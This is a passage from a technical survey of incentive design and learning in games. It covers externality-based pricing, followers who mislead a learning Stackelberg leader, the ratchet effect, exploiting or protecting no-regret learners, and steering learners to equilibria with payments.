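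The result requires the planner to see every action and the agents to reach the new equilibrium as soon as the price changes. The agents' marginal costs must be polynomials of a degree the planner knows and satisfy the convexity condition that makes the equilibrium unique. In one simulation, the true marginal costs were built from sine functions, which the planner approximated with cubic polynomials. Its prices moved close to the right ones but never reached them, and further probing would not have removed the remaining error.

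The problem is simpler when agents do not affect one another, as when households schedule their own electricity use, because the principal does not have to separate an agent's own costs from the effects of other agents. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026) treated this case in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* before extending the method to agents who interact. The proof in the earlier paper required γ to be at least ⅔, so the later paper also improved the guarantee.

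### When the agents' payoffs fluctuate

The basic switching policy assumes that noise affects only the record of the prices, as might happen if a statistical agency estimated the agents' preferences from imperfect data. If the payoffs themselves fluctuate, ordinary least squares, which fits a line by minimizing squared errors, gives the wrong answer no matter how many observations the planner has.

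A user alone on the channel might have a marginal gain of 15 + s − 2x, where x is the load and s is a random daily shock. At a price of p, the user sends (15 + s − p)/2. To estimate how fast the marginal gain falls with load, the planner fits a line for price as a function of load. The true slope is −2. But the loads vary because of both the shocks and the prices, and the planner treats all of this variation as if it came from the prices. If the shocks and the prices have the same variance, the estimated slope is −1, so the planner concludes that the user's marginal gain falls half as fast as it really does.

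Vasileiou and colleagues solve this by having the planner repeat each probing price. In the example, the user's loads on two days with the same price contain different shocks, so the two loads vary together only because of the price. Dividing the covariance of the price and one load by the covariance of the two loads gives the correct slope of −2. With a single user and a straight line, the planner could also fit the load as a function of the price, but this does not work in general when costs are nonlinear. The full method uses three responses to each probing price, the third to check that the loads are safely inside their range. It has the same rates as before if the shocks are bounded, independent each time and small enough relative to the range of actions.

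This planner still can't stop the shocks from moving the agents away from the target. Vasileiou and colleagues therefore compare it with a planner who knows the agents' average payoffs and charges the ideal price every time, but faces the same shocks.

### Setting the price to the observed externality

The planner can avoid estimating whole payoff functions if it can measure the harm that each agent is currently doing to the others. In the method of Maheshwari and colleagues, the planner moves each agent's price part of the way toward its current externality:

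new price = (1 − β) × old price + β × observed externality,

where β is between 0 and 1. In the channel, each unit that one user sends costs the other half of its own load. The table shows what happens if the planner moves the price the whole way each time, after the users have reached equilibrium.

| Round | Price | Load of each user | Observed externality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
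| 3 | 2.4 | 5.04 | 2.52 |
| 4 | 2.52 | 4.992 | 2.496 |

Each step reverses the sign of the error in the price and shrinks it to a fifth of its size, so the price quickly approaches 2.5. The price can stop changing only when it equals the externality, which makes the equilibrium socially optimal, as explained earlier. If the social cost is strictly convex, the method has only one fixed point.

The planner doesn't need to probe at random. The agents may use any rule that would lead them to the equilibrium if prices stayed fixed, such as playing best responses or following the slope of their payoffs. In the general proof, prices must change ever more slowly relative to the agents' actions, so that the agents stay close to equilibrium. For example, the agents' steps could shrink as k^(−0.6) and the planner's as 1/k, where k is the number of rounds.

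However, the method will not reveal a mistake in the marginal costs the planner uses to calculate the externality. If the channel's planner believes the interference coefficient is 1 when it is ½, its prices and the loads both settle at about 4.3, and the total is about 73.5 instead of 75. The users' behaviour will not look wrong to this planner, but a planner who charged the two users different prices could discover the true coefficient.

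In some settings, the planner can calculate an agent's externality without knowing the agents' private costs. If each electricity customer's cost depends only on its own use, and the customers together impose a public cost on the grid, a customer's externality is its marginal effect on the public cost, so the planner doesn't need to know what electricity is worth to anyone. On a road network, a driver's externality on each road is the number of drivers using it multiplied by the rate at which an extra driver increases the travel time. The planner can set tolls from traffic counts and these rates, without knowing where each driver is going.

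Maheshwari and colleagues proved that, in a class of games with quadratic costs, the prices converge from any starting point if the matrix describing how the agents affect one another is symmetric and positive definite. For road networks, they proved convergence only when the tolls start close enough to the right ones and drivers use every route tied for cheapest at the final tolls.

### Why following the slope can fail

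The planner could instead estimate how a small change in each price would affect the social cost, and then change the prices in the direction that reduces it. This gradient method needs more information than the externality update, because the planner must know how the equilibrium will shift when prices change. Maheshwari and colleagues show that it can also get stuck, even in a game with two roads.

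One unit of traffic travels between two places by two roads, and the travel time on each road equals the amount of traffic on it. Total travel time is lowest, at ½, when the traffic splits evenly, which happens whenever the tolls are equal. If one toll exceeds the other by more than 1, everyone takes the road with the lower toll, and total travel time is 1. A small change in either toll then changes nobody's route. The gradient of total travel time with respect to the tolls is therefore zero, so the planner leaves the tolls unchanged.

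Under the externality update, the planner moves each road's toll toward the amount of traffic on it. Suppose the tolls start at 3 and 0, so all the traffic is on the second road, and each update moves them halfway. The tolls become 1.5 and 0.5, then 0.75 and 0.75. The traffic now divides equally, and both tolls gradually fall to 0.5, where they stay.

If the planner in this game moved the tolls the whole way each time, they would go from 3 and 0 to 0 and 1, then to 1 and 0, and then back again, with all the traffic switching roads each time. Full steps worked in the channel because the error shrank with each one. A planner who doesn't know how strongly agents will respond is safer with smaller steps, though they take longer to correct a bad price.

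### Actions with lasting effects

The budget-balanced rules of Zhang and colleagues for shared systems, such as a region's pollution, require the planner to know the agents' preferences. A planner who knows how actions affect the state of the system, but not how much each agent cares about that state, can estimate these preferences by probing the agents over many seasons. At the start of each season, the planner announces the payments for every period in that season. The agents respond with equilibrium plans for the whole season, and at the end the planner sees a noisy record of the state and everyone's actions.

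This planner probes in every season instead of switching between probing and using its estimates. It calculates the payments that would be best if its estimates were correct, then adds a random amount whose size in season h is proportional to h^(−γ). Smaller probes lower the total less each time but also provide less information. In the channel, charging both users 2.5 too much lowers the total by 3, while charging them 0.25 too much lowers it by only 0.03. But if the planner's measurements of the loads are noisy, it needs about 100 of the smaller probes to learn as much as from one larger probe, so the total loss is the same, though spread over more rounds.

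Noise in the record also biases ordinary least squares here. Zhang and colleagues remove the bias by subtracting a correction based on the noise's variance, which the planner must know. They prove that the estimates then converge to the true preferences. They also prove that two averages tend to zero, the planner's loss compared with a fully informed planner and the gap between what it collects and what it pays out.

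The guaranteed rates depend heavily on the number of variables n needed to describe the state. The fastest guaranteed decline in the average loss comes from setting γ = 1/(4n + 2). Apart from a very slowly growing factor, the average loss after H seasons is then at most of the order of

H^(−1/(2n + 1)).

With one state variable, the planner may need 8 times as many seasons to halve this bound, and with five it may need about 2,000 times as many. The budget gap may close even more slowly, since halving its bound can take 64 times as many seasons with one variable. These are upper limits, and the planner could do much better in a particular game. But if a season is a year, as it might be for a pollution agreement between countries, the guarantee has little practical use even with one variable.

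## Agents who mislead a planner that is learning

The learning methods in the last section assume that agents respond sincerely, but an agent who expects to meet the same planner again may do better by giving up some payoff now to mislead the planner.

### Imitating false payoffs

In Conitzer's game, a leader who learns from a sincere follower ends up playing U with a probability p close to ½, which gives the leader about 2.5 and the follower about 0.5. If the follower instead plays R only when the probability of D is at least 0.99, the leader finds the switching point at p = 0.01. The leader commits to that p because it yields 2.01, while any higher p yields at most 1. The follower's payoff rises to 0.99.

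If the leader searches by bisection for ten rounds, a deceptive follower earns about 2.5 less during the search than it would by answering sincerely. It then earns about 0.49 more in every later round, so it makes up this loss within six rounds. The leader cannot detect the lie from the follower's answers, because a follower who really got 99 instead of 1 from the outcome U and L would give the same answers.

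Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, worked out how far a follower can take this. Let M be the most that the leader can be sure of getting whatever the follower does:

M = max_p min_b u_1(p, b),

where p is the leader's mixture and b the follower's action. A follower who knows the leader's payoffs can make an outcome look like the leader's best commitment exactly when that outcome gives the leader at least M. It cannot push the leader below M, because the leader could always commit to the mixture that guarantees M. For any other outcome, the follower could play the intended action at the intended mixture, and answer every other mixture with whatever hurts the leader most.

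A suspicious leader might notice that no real payoffs would produce such answers. Birmpas and colleagues proved that the follower can always find a payoff table that has the same effect, and that it can do so in polynomial time. For each of its actions b, it solves a linear program that maximizes its true payoff u_2(p, b) subject to u_1(p, b) ≥ M. It takes the best solution, p* and b*, and constructs payoffs to imitate. In the simplest case, it pretends that each of its other actions gives it the negative of the leader's payoff, and that b* gives it

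−u_1(p, k) + u_1(p*, b*) − u_1(p, b*),

where k is the other action that is worst for the leader at p*. The action b* then looks like a best response only at mixtures where it gives the leader no more than it does at p*. In Conitzer's game, with R at p = 0.01 as the target, the false payoffs are −p from L and −p + (0.01 − p) from R. The follower therefore seems to prefer R only when p is below 0.01.

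M is 1 in this game, so the leader could get even less than 2.01. If the follower always answers L, the leader learns to play U and each gets 1, the same as without commitment. This gives the follower slightly more than the 0.99 it could hold out for, so a follower who cares only about its own payoff has no reason to leave the leader any benefit from committing.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, removed the assumption that the follower knows the leader's payoffs. Their follower reports different false payoffs and observes how the leader commits in response to each. For example, if the follower reports that action b is best for it whatever the leader does, the leader's commitment reveals which of the leader's actions are best against b. If two outcomes are both optimal for the leader against the same report, the follower learns that the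 leader values them equally. The follower needs only polynomially many such reports to find its best deception, whereas a leader may need exponentially many trials to learn a follower's responses.

The result requires the leader to treat every report as coming from a different follower, as an online platform might if one user opened many accounts. The follower must also be able to check whether any particular outcome is among the leader's best, which requires more information than it would get from seeing one commitment. Chen and colleagues report that, even when the leader knows about the danger, finding or approximating the best rule to counteract such deception is NP-hard.

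### The ratchet effect

Economists study a similar problem, called the ratchet effect, in employment and regulation. Workers who show that they can produce more may face a higher target the next year, so they hold back.

Suppose a firm needs the same job done in each of two years, and a contractor's cost is either 2 or 6. The firm offers 3 in the first year. If the contractor accepts, the firm infers that the cost is 2 and offers 2 in the second year. If the contractor refuses, the firm infers that the cost is 6 and offers 6. A contractor with a cost of 2 makes a total profit of 1 by accepting the first offer and 4 by refusing it, so it refuses. To get it to accept, the firm would have to offer at least 6 in the first year, but a contractor with a cost of 6 would accept that too, and the firm would learn nothing.

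The firm could get the cheap contractor to accept by binding itself to pay 3 in both years, but it would then have to ignore what it learned in the first year. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, therefore attribute the ratchet effect to a lack of commitment. The leader in Conitzer's game keeps its promise within each round, but it hasn't promised to ignore in later rounds what the follower has answered, so the follower has the same reason to hide its payoffs.

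Agents may also exaggerate their performance. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (2020) models an agent that can pay to make a project look better than it is while the principal decides whether to continue it. If the agent is very patient, it manipulates the results so heavily that the principal learns nothing useful. Some noise in the monitoring may help the principal, because very transparent results encourage the agent to inflate them.

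### Waiting before using what agents reveal

One remedy relies on agents who care less about the future than the planner does. An agent with discount factor γ values a payoff t rounds from now at γ^t times the same payoff today, perhaps because it is impatient or may leave before then. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, have the planner wait D rounds before it uses a response. If the most an agent can gain or lose in one round is 1, everything it could gain by misleading the planner is worth at most

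γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, this is 9 if the planner uses each response in the next round, but only about 0.05 if it waits 50 rounds.

In Conitzer's game, a follower who answers L when R is better gives up 1 − 2p. With the delay of 50 rounds, it will do this only if p is between about 0.474 and ½. A leader who commits to a p slightly below 0.474 can therefore rely on the follower to answer R, and gets about 2.47, much better than 2.01.

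The follower may still lie when p is very close to ½, and there a wrong answer costs the leader about 2. The planner therefore needs a learning method that tolerates false answers near the boundaries between responses. It can keep learning during the delay by running 50 copies of the method in turn, but this could multiply its regret by 50. It usually does better to keep one rule for a batch of rounds and update it only at the end. For a defender who protects n targets against one attacker, Haghtalab and colleagues obtain a regret over T rounds of the order of

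n(log T + 1/(1 − γ)),

apart from logarithmic factors. A defender who doesn't know γ can run several versions with longer and longer delays, though the guarantee is then weaker.

The necessary delay depends heavily on the agent's patience. To reduce the value of later gains to 0.05, the planner must wait about 760 rounds if γ is 0.99 and about 9,900 if it is 0.999. No delay is enough for an agent who doesn't discount at all. Discounting is a plausible assumption for a shopper facing a large retailer, but less so for a regulated company that expects to outlast the officials who set its prices.

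### Many agents and honest reports

An agent has less reason to mislead the planner if its own response hardly affects the rule. Suppose a planner charges n users the same price, based on their average load, and each unit of average load adds ½ to the price. A user with the same private cost as on the shared channel, who would normally send 5 units, cuts its load by d. This costs it d² now. The price then falls by d/(2n), which saves the user about 2.5d/n in each round that the lower price lasts. If it lasts for T rounds, the best cut is

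d = 1.25T/n.

With 1,000 users and a price that lasts one round, the user cuts its load by about 0.001. If the price lasts 1,000 rounds, the user cuts its load by 1.25, a quarter of the total. A large population therefore protects the planner only if users far outnumber the rounds that each response affects.

Having many agents can also make the principal's promises more credible. In *Turning the Ratchet* (2024), a principal who learns that one agent has low costs and exploits it risks losing information from the others. This risk restrains the principal, so agents have less reason to hide their costs.

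Another remedy is to remove the immediate gain from lying in each round, as VCG payments do, but today's report may still affect later rounds. Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2025), in *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation*, study a planner who gives one item, such as computing time, to one of several agents each round while staying within long-term limits on energy or money. A standard method puts an internal price on each scarce input and adjusts it after every round, but agents can misreport their demand to influence these prices.

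One mechanism adjusts the VCG payments for the internal prices and keeps those prices fixed for long periods, which delays any gain from a lie. It also includes random exploration rounds, so that an agent who lies loses more now than it can gain later. If agents discount the future and draw new values independently each round, there is an equilibrium in which they report nearly honestly in most rounds. The welfare loss over T rounds grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can guarantee slower growth even when agents are honest. However, this measure of welfare ignores the agents' payments, which the planner in this model cannot return to them.

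### Learning to Lead

*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) combines delay with reports. Each round has a private type and a hidden action, as in Myerson's model, and a single agent draws a new type every round. The planner announces a lottery over its own decisions for each type the agent might report. It sees only the reports and its own payoffs, and it does not know either side's payoff function or the agent's discount factor. The agent knows everything, including the planner's algorithm.

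The planner delays its use of each response by repeating the same rule, or by using a dummy rule that ignores the reports. If no payoff is larger than B in size and the delay is ℓ rounds, a report or action can cost the agent at most

2Bγ^ℓ/(1 − γ)

in the current round. The planner uses longer delays in longer games, so the delay is eventually long enough for any γ below 1.

The planner can learn even from false reports, because the agent always picks roughly the lottery it likes best. That choice would be the same if all the agent's payoffs doubled or rose by the same amount, so the planner only needs to know the direction of each type's list of payoffs. With three possible decisions, this direction is a point on a circle. The planner offers lotteries for three neighbouring points. If the agent ever chooses the middle one, some type's direction lies in the sector around that point. The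 planner then halves the sector and tests again. With more decisions, it finds one angle at a time and matches the angles of the same type.

The planner then has to learn which rules are profitable. It considers only rules under which honesty is strictly best for all the preferences that still fit its observations. It picks the one with the highest payoff that is still plausible, and improves its estimates as it goes.

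In sufficiently long games, the expected regret is at most

C√T(log T)³,

measured against the best rule for a fully informed planner facing an agent who ignores the future. The constant C can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Even if C were 1 and payoffs lay between 0 and 1, the bound would be smaller than T itself only after about 25 million rounds. In a game of a million rounds, the algorithm would spend about 530,000 of them estimating the agent's preferences. The theorem also requires finite sets of types and actions, and Wu and colleagues leave the case of several agents open.

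### One patient agent

When the agent is as patient as the planner, the planner may gain nothing from learning. Suppose a seller offers an item to the same buyer in every round, and the buyer's value for it is fixed at 8, 35 or 96, with equal probability. A fixed price of 96 earns 32 per round on average. If the seller instead commits to charging 96 in the first of two rounds and 35 in the second after a refusal, a buyer with a value of 96 will refuse the first offer to get the lower price, and the seller will earn only about 11.7 per round on average. Albert and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which they call the No Learning Theorem. It states that against a patient buyer with a fixed value, no pricing policy earns more on average than the best fixed price. This is because the buyer, knowing the seller's policy, in effect chooses from a menu of total purchases and total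 payments, and no such menu earns more on average than a single well-chosen price.

Pricing is a special case. If the same seller can charge only 22, 40 or 61, its best fixed policy is to choose randomly between 22 and 61, with an average price of 35, which earns about 23.3 per round. Over two rounds, it earns about 26.2 per round by charging 61 first and switching to the random price only after a refusal. A buyer with a value of 96 accepts 61 twice, because buying in both rounds is worth 70 to it and waiting for the random price is worth only 61.

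Albert and colleagues also give a general condition under which learning helps. Some group of follower types must respond to the leader's best fixed commitment with actions that no other type would choose. The leader plays this commitment in every round but the last, then switches to its best commitment against that group if it has seen the group's responses in every earlier round. A follower outside the group would lose by pretending in each of those rounds and could gain only in the last, so it does not pretend if the game is long enough. If followers' payoffs are random and no action of the leader is always best, the probability that such a group exists tends to one as the number of types grows. The leader must know how likely each type is and commit to the whole policy in advance. This policy improves only the last round, so its average gain is small in a long game, though the best policy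 may gain more.

Without such a binding policy, the planner may never reach its Stackelberg payoff. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies two equally patient players who each choose an algorithm for a long repeated game whose payoffs only one of them fully knows. The informed player can always get its Stackelberg payoff in some equilibrium, but in some games no equilibrium gives the uninformed player its own. In these games, the uninformed player either never learns enough or cannot fully use what it learns, because if it did, the informed player would switch to an algorithm that reveals less.

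## Guiding agents who are themselves learning

The agents in the last two sections knew their own payoffs and worked out how to respond to the planner's rule, sincerely or not. Many agents instead learn from experience. For instance, a bidding program in a repeated auction may start with no information about which bids are profitable and gradually shift toward those that have done well. Such an agent does not try to manipulate the planner, but its response to the current rule also depends on its experience under earlier rules.

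### Regret and memory

Let a_t and b_t be the leader's and the learner's actions in round t. The learner's external regret after T rounds is

max_b Σ_t u_2(a_t, b) − Σ_t u_2(a_t, b_t),

which is how much more it would have earned by always playing its best single action. For a no-regret learner, this amount grows more slowly than T, so the average per round vanishes. One common method, multiplicative weights, gives each action a probability proportional to

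exp(η × the total that the action would have earned so far).

With a learning rate η of about 1/√T, this method's regret grows no faster than √T, apart from a factor that depends on the number of actions.

Multiplicative weights is also mean-based, meaning it rarely plays an action whose total past payoff is clearly below another's. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) call a method γ-mean-based if, whenever an action trails another by more than γT, the method plays it with probability at most γ. The method is mean-based if γ tends to zero as T grows.

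Swap regret is a stricter measure. It compares what the learner earned with what it would have earned by replacing each of its actions consistently, for example by playing M every time it played R and leaving its other choices alone:

max_π Σ_t u_2(a_t, π(b_t)) − Σ_t u_2(a_t, b_t),

where π assigns a replacement to every action. A learner can have no external regret and still have a lot of swap regret, because no single action would have been better in every round.

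When the follower learns from past rounds, the leader in Conitzer's game can get its Stackelberg payoff of 2.5 without randomizing. Suppose the leader plays D for the first half of the rounds and U for the second half. A mean-based learner soon settles on R, the best response to D. After the switch to U, L earns more per round than R, but its total catches up with R's only in the last round. The learner therefore plays R almost throughout, and the leader averages 2.5.

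### Earning the Stackelberg payoff, and sometimes more

A leader who knows the payoffs does not need to know which method the learner uses. Deng and colleagues proved that it can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg payoff from any no-regret learner by repeating one mixture, chosen so that the intended response is strictly best. (They assume that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, which ensures that such a mixture exists.)

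In Conitzer's game, suppose the learner's regret is at most √T and the leader plays U with probability ½ − d in every round. R then earns the learner 2d more than L, so the learner can play L in at most √T/(2d) rounds. The leader loses 2 in each of those rounds, and it gives up d in every round by staying below ½. Its average payoff is therefore at least

2.5 − d − 1/(d√T).

Over a million rounds, d = 0.01 and d = 0.1 both guarantee 2.39. The best choice, about 0.03, guarantees about 2.44.

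With three actions for the learner, a leader may be able to do much better than its Stackelberg payoff. This game is adapted from one by Deng and colleagues, with the leader choosing the row and its payoff listed first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader profits only when it plays Bottom and the follower plays Right. A follower who sees the leader's mixed strategy will play Right only if the probability of Bottom is at most ½. The leader then gets at most 0 on average, so its Stackelberg payoff is 0.

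Suppose the leader now plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500, against a learner who always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far. After 500 rounds the totals are 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. Once the leader switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within 50 rounds, while Middle needs all 500 to return to zero. The learner therefore plays Right for about 450 rounds, although Middle would earn it more in each of them. The leader collects about 900 in total, an average of 0.9 per round over the 1,000 rounds.

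The learner ends with a total of about 0, and no single action would have earned more, so it has no external regret. But its swap regret is 450, because it would have earned that much more by playing Middle whenever it played Right.

A learner with no swap regret is safe from this kind of exploitation. Over the rounds in which it plays some action b, the leader's actions average out to a mixture. If b were clearly worse than another action against that mixture, the learner would have swap regret. So b is almost a best response to the mixture, and the leader earns no more in those rounds than it could by committing to the mixture. Deng and colleagues use this argument to prove that the leader cannot beat its Stackelberg payoff by more than a vanishing amount per round. The same limit applies to every no-regret learner with only two actions, because no external regret then implies no swap regret.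 It also applies in zero-sum games.

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, proved that low swap regret is also necessary for this protection. If a learning method has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which a leader earns R/2 more than its Stackelberg total. Learners can get the protection fairly easily, since known methods keep swap regret to the order of √(TN log N) over T rounds with N actions. It is harder to get when the learner has a private type that changes from round to round, such as a buyer's value for today's item. Running a separate low-swap-regret method for each type is then not enough. Mansour and colleagues define a stronger condition that guarantees protection, but the running time of their method grows with N^C for C types, which is ten billion for ten actions and ten types.

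*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) describes earlier work in which a seller captures nearly all the gains from trade with a mean-based buyer, who lacks this protection. This is more than the seller could get from a strategic buyer.

With several learners, the leader's guarantee is weaker. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the leader gets less than its Stackelberg payoff, which is what it would get if the followers answered its commitment with a Nash equilibrium. The leader can still guarantee what it would get if they answered with a correlated equilibrium.

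### Planning the best sequence of actions

The leader in the three-action game had an easy plan. In general, a leader has to move the learner's totals through a space with one dimension per action, giving up payoff in some regions to reach better ones. Deng and colleagues showed that planning against a mean-based learner amounts to a control problem of this kind, but left open how to solve it.

Assos and colleagues proved that, in general, no fast method exists for planning against a learner that uses multiplicative weights, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof encodes a version of the travelling salesman problem in the game. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, October 2026) extended the result to a broad class of mean-based methods. Even a leader who knows the learner's exact method and may use mixed actions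 cannot always quickly compute a plan that comes within cT of the best sequence of single actions, where c is a positive constant, so the loss per round does not vanish in longer games.

The proof starts from a network in which it is hard to find a large set of points with no links between them. In the corresponding game, the leader can "activate" a point and then "harvest" it.

- Activating a point raises the learner's total for an action that rewards the leader during harvesting.
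- Harvesting brings that total down again, so each activation pays only for a limited time.
- Activating a point also raises the totals of alarm actions, one for each of its links. If the leader activates both ends of a link, the alarm overtakes the rewarding actions, and the learner plays it instead.

A leader can earn a lot only by activating many unlinked points, so a nearly optimal plan would reveal a large unlinked set. This was difficult to prove for a leader that spreads its probability over many actions. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis did so by grouping the rounds into stages and recovering an unlinked set from how often the leader activated each point.

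This hardness result is a worst-case one about games whose number of actions grows with the number of rounds, though the growth may be very slow. Assos and colleagues cite a fast method for planning against multiplicative weights when each player has only two actions. Planning is also easy in zero-sum games, where a leader that plays a best response to the learner's current mixture in every round falls short of the best plan's total by no more than the bound on the learner's regret. In any game with known payoffs that meets the condition of Deng and colleagues, the leader can still secure roughly its Stackelberg payoff by repeating one mixture, so the hardness concerns only what it could earn beyond that.

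### Steering with promised payments

A planner who can pay the agents has a more direct way to influence what they learn. Consider two hunters who each choose between stag and hare:

| | Agent 2 hunts stag | Agent 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Stag is the better choice only for an agent who expects the other to hunt stag at least three quarters of the time. Two learners who start by choosing at random find that hare earns 3 on average and stag only 2, so they drift toward hare.

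If the planner promises slightly more than 3 to anyone who hunts stag alone, stag becomes dominant. Agents who reason this out will both hunt stag, so for them this is one of the zero-cost promises described earlier. Learners, however, need time to discover that stag is better. While each still hunts stag half of the time, one of them hunts alone in half of the rounds, and the planner has to pay.

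How much the planner pays depends on how fast the agents learn. Suppose both agents use multiplicative weights with η = 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. They start out equally likely to choose stag or hare, and after each round they see what either action would have earned. If the planner promises 4 to a lone stag hunter, stag always earns 1 more than hare. The planner can then expect to pay about 400 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.04 per round, and about 4,000 over a million rounds, or 0.004 per round. The total grows because the learning rate is lower in the longer game, but the average shrinks.

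A smaller promise can cost the planner more. If the agents start out choosing stag only once in a thousand rounds, a promise of 4 costs about 800 over 10,000 rounds, while a promise of 3.1 costs about 1,580. The smaller promise gives the agents only a slight reason to change while they still mostly hunt hare, so they hunt stag alone more often before both have switched.

In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) developed a method that works whatever no-regret algorithms the agents use. The target is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. An agent who plays its part of the target receives a small bonus α if everyone else does too, and a bonus of 1 + α if anyone else deviates. An agent who deviates receives no bonus.

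The extra 1 compensates an agent for the others' mistakes, and the bonus makes the target strictly better even for an agent who would otherwise be indifferent. Deviating costs an agent at least α, so if each of n agents has regret of at most R, they deviate at most nR/α times between them. The average payment to an agent is then at most

α + nR/(αT).

A smaller bonus costs less per round but lets the agents deviate for longer. A bonus of α = √(nR/T) best balances the two effects. If R grows as √T, both the average payment and the share of rounds with a deviation then shrink at least as fast as T^(−1/4). In the stag hunt, the average cost falls faster, as 1/√T, because no bonus is needed when both agents comply. Hunting stag together already earns each agent 1 more than switching to hare.

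### Why no fixed budget is enough

A no-regret guarantee does not ensure that a planner can spend a fixed sum moving the agents to joint stag and then leave them there, although this would work with some learners.

Suppose the planner has 300 to spend and offers payments only for hunting stag alone. Two agents could both hunt hare unless the planner promises one of them more than 3 for hunting stag, in which case that agent accepts and the other keeps hunting hare. The planner can afford this fewer than 100 times. Each time, the agent hunting hare gets 3 when it could have got 4 by joining in, so its regret rises by 1. Once the planner can no longer make a large enough offer, both agents hunt hare forever, each playing a best response to the other. Neither agent's regret ever reaches 100, so it stays within a limit of √T once T exceeds 10,000.

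Zhang and colleagues use this kind of behaviour to prove that for any fixed total budget, there are no-regret learners the planner cannot steer in a simple coordination game. The planner's total spending must be allowed to grow with the number of rounds, though its average spending per round can approach zero.

### Limits on what payments can reach

The planner in the stag hunt sees what both agents do. In a game with several stages, a planner may see only the moves agents actually make, not what they would have done at points play never reached. Zhang and colleagues show that a fixed cap on payments per round can then make steering impossible.

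Their example is a stag hunt with n hunters. In most rounds, a randomly picked hunter chooses alone, and stag is then worthless. Occasionally all n choose in turn, starting from a random hunter, and the round ends as soon as anyone picks hare. If everyone is used to hunting hare, the planner has to promise to pay a hunter who moves first and chooses stag when a later hunter spoils the hunt. That happens so rarely that the promised payment must exceed n/2 to outweigh the value of hare. Any fixed cap on payments is therefore too low once there are enough hunters. Steering becomes possible again if the cap can grow with the number of rounds, but the guaranteed rate falls to T^(−1/8).

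If the target is an equilibrium in which agents randomize, the planner may also need to give advice. Zhang and colleagues describe a game whose best equilibrium is mixed and cannot be reached with vanishing payments alone. When the planner can send private recommendations, it can make following them the target, which also lets it steer agents to correlated equilibria.

The planner must keep paying to hold learners at a target that is not an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma from the section on unique implementation, each agent gains 2 by defecting when the other cooperates. Learners who cooperated in nearly every round would therefore build up regret unless the planner paid each of them about 2 per round, so the price of 4 recurs every round. Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025), in *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, likewise found that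 in an investment game with an uncertain economy, payments whose average shrinks to zero are not enough for some targets, even if the planner also sends the players public signals about the economy.

### Learning a game by paying its players

The planner had to know the stag hunt's payoffs to work out that 3 was the critical promise. A planner who does not know them could try the search used earlier on sincere agents, raising the payment for an action until the agent switches, but this search is unreliable with learning agents because they have memory.

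Suppose an agent earns 0.5 more per round from action A than from action B. The planner pays nothing for 1,000 rounds, then starts paying 0.7 per round for B. B is now better by 0.2 per round, but its total is 500 behind, so an agent who chooses the action with the higher past total needs another 2,500 rounds to switch. A planner who watched only the first 1,000 of those rounds would wrongly conclude that 0.7 is too little.

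*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem for a single agent by having the planner play against it. After each round, the planner lowers the payment for the action the agent just chose and raises the payments for the others, keeping their sum fixed. This works to minimize the agent's total reward, so the interaction is a zero-sum game. The planner's only optimal payments in this game make all actions equally attractive to the agent. For example, if A is worth 0.5 more to the agent than B before payments, and the payments must add up to 2, they average close to 0.75 for A and 1.25 for B. The planner can then infer the difference in value from the difference in average payments.

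The planner can make these adjustments without knowing the agent's payoffs, since the direction of each change depends only on what the agent did. The method works because the average strategies of two no-regret learners in a zero-sum game approach an equilibrium, so it covers any no-regret agent, however long its memory. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. As with the channel's users, the planner learns only the differences in payoff between an agent's own actions.

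With several agents, the planner studies one at a time while holding the others' actions fixed. To do this, it signals an action to each of the others and pays 2 for following it, which is more than any agent could gain by disobeying when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. It repeats this for every combination of the others' actions. The number of rounds is polynomial in the number of action combinations, which exceeds a million for 20 agents with two actions each. Any method that has to learn the whole game faces this growth, because each round reveals only a limited amount of information.

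Once it has estimated the payoffs, the planner can compute a target and steer the agents to it, adding a little to each payment to cover errors in its estimates. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the planner weighs its payments against its gains, so it may keep paying for an outcome that would not be an equilibrium without payments. They prove that its average net payoff over T rounds approaches its payoff in the best correlated equilibrium with payments, with a shortfall that shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4). They also show that no planner can do better in the long run against some no-regret learners, even if it knows the game from the start.

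### Learning and steering at the same time

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, November 2026) combines these tasks for games with several stages. The planner does not know the agents' payoffs at the start and sees only how each round ended and the path that led there. Earlier methods for such games either assumed that the planner knew the payoffs or let it see the agents' full strategies.

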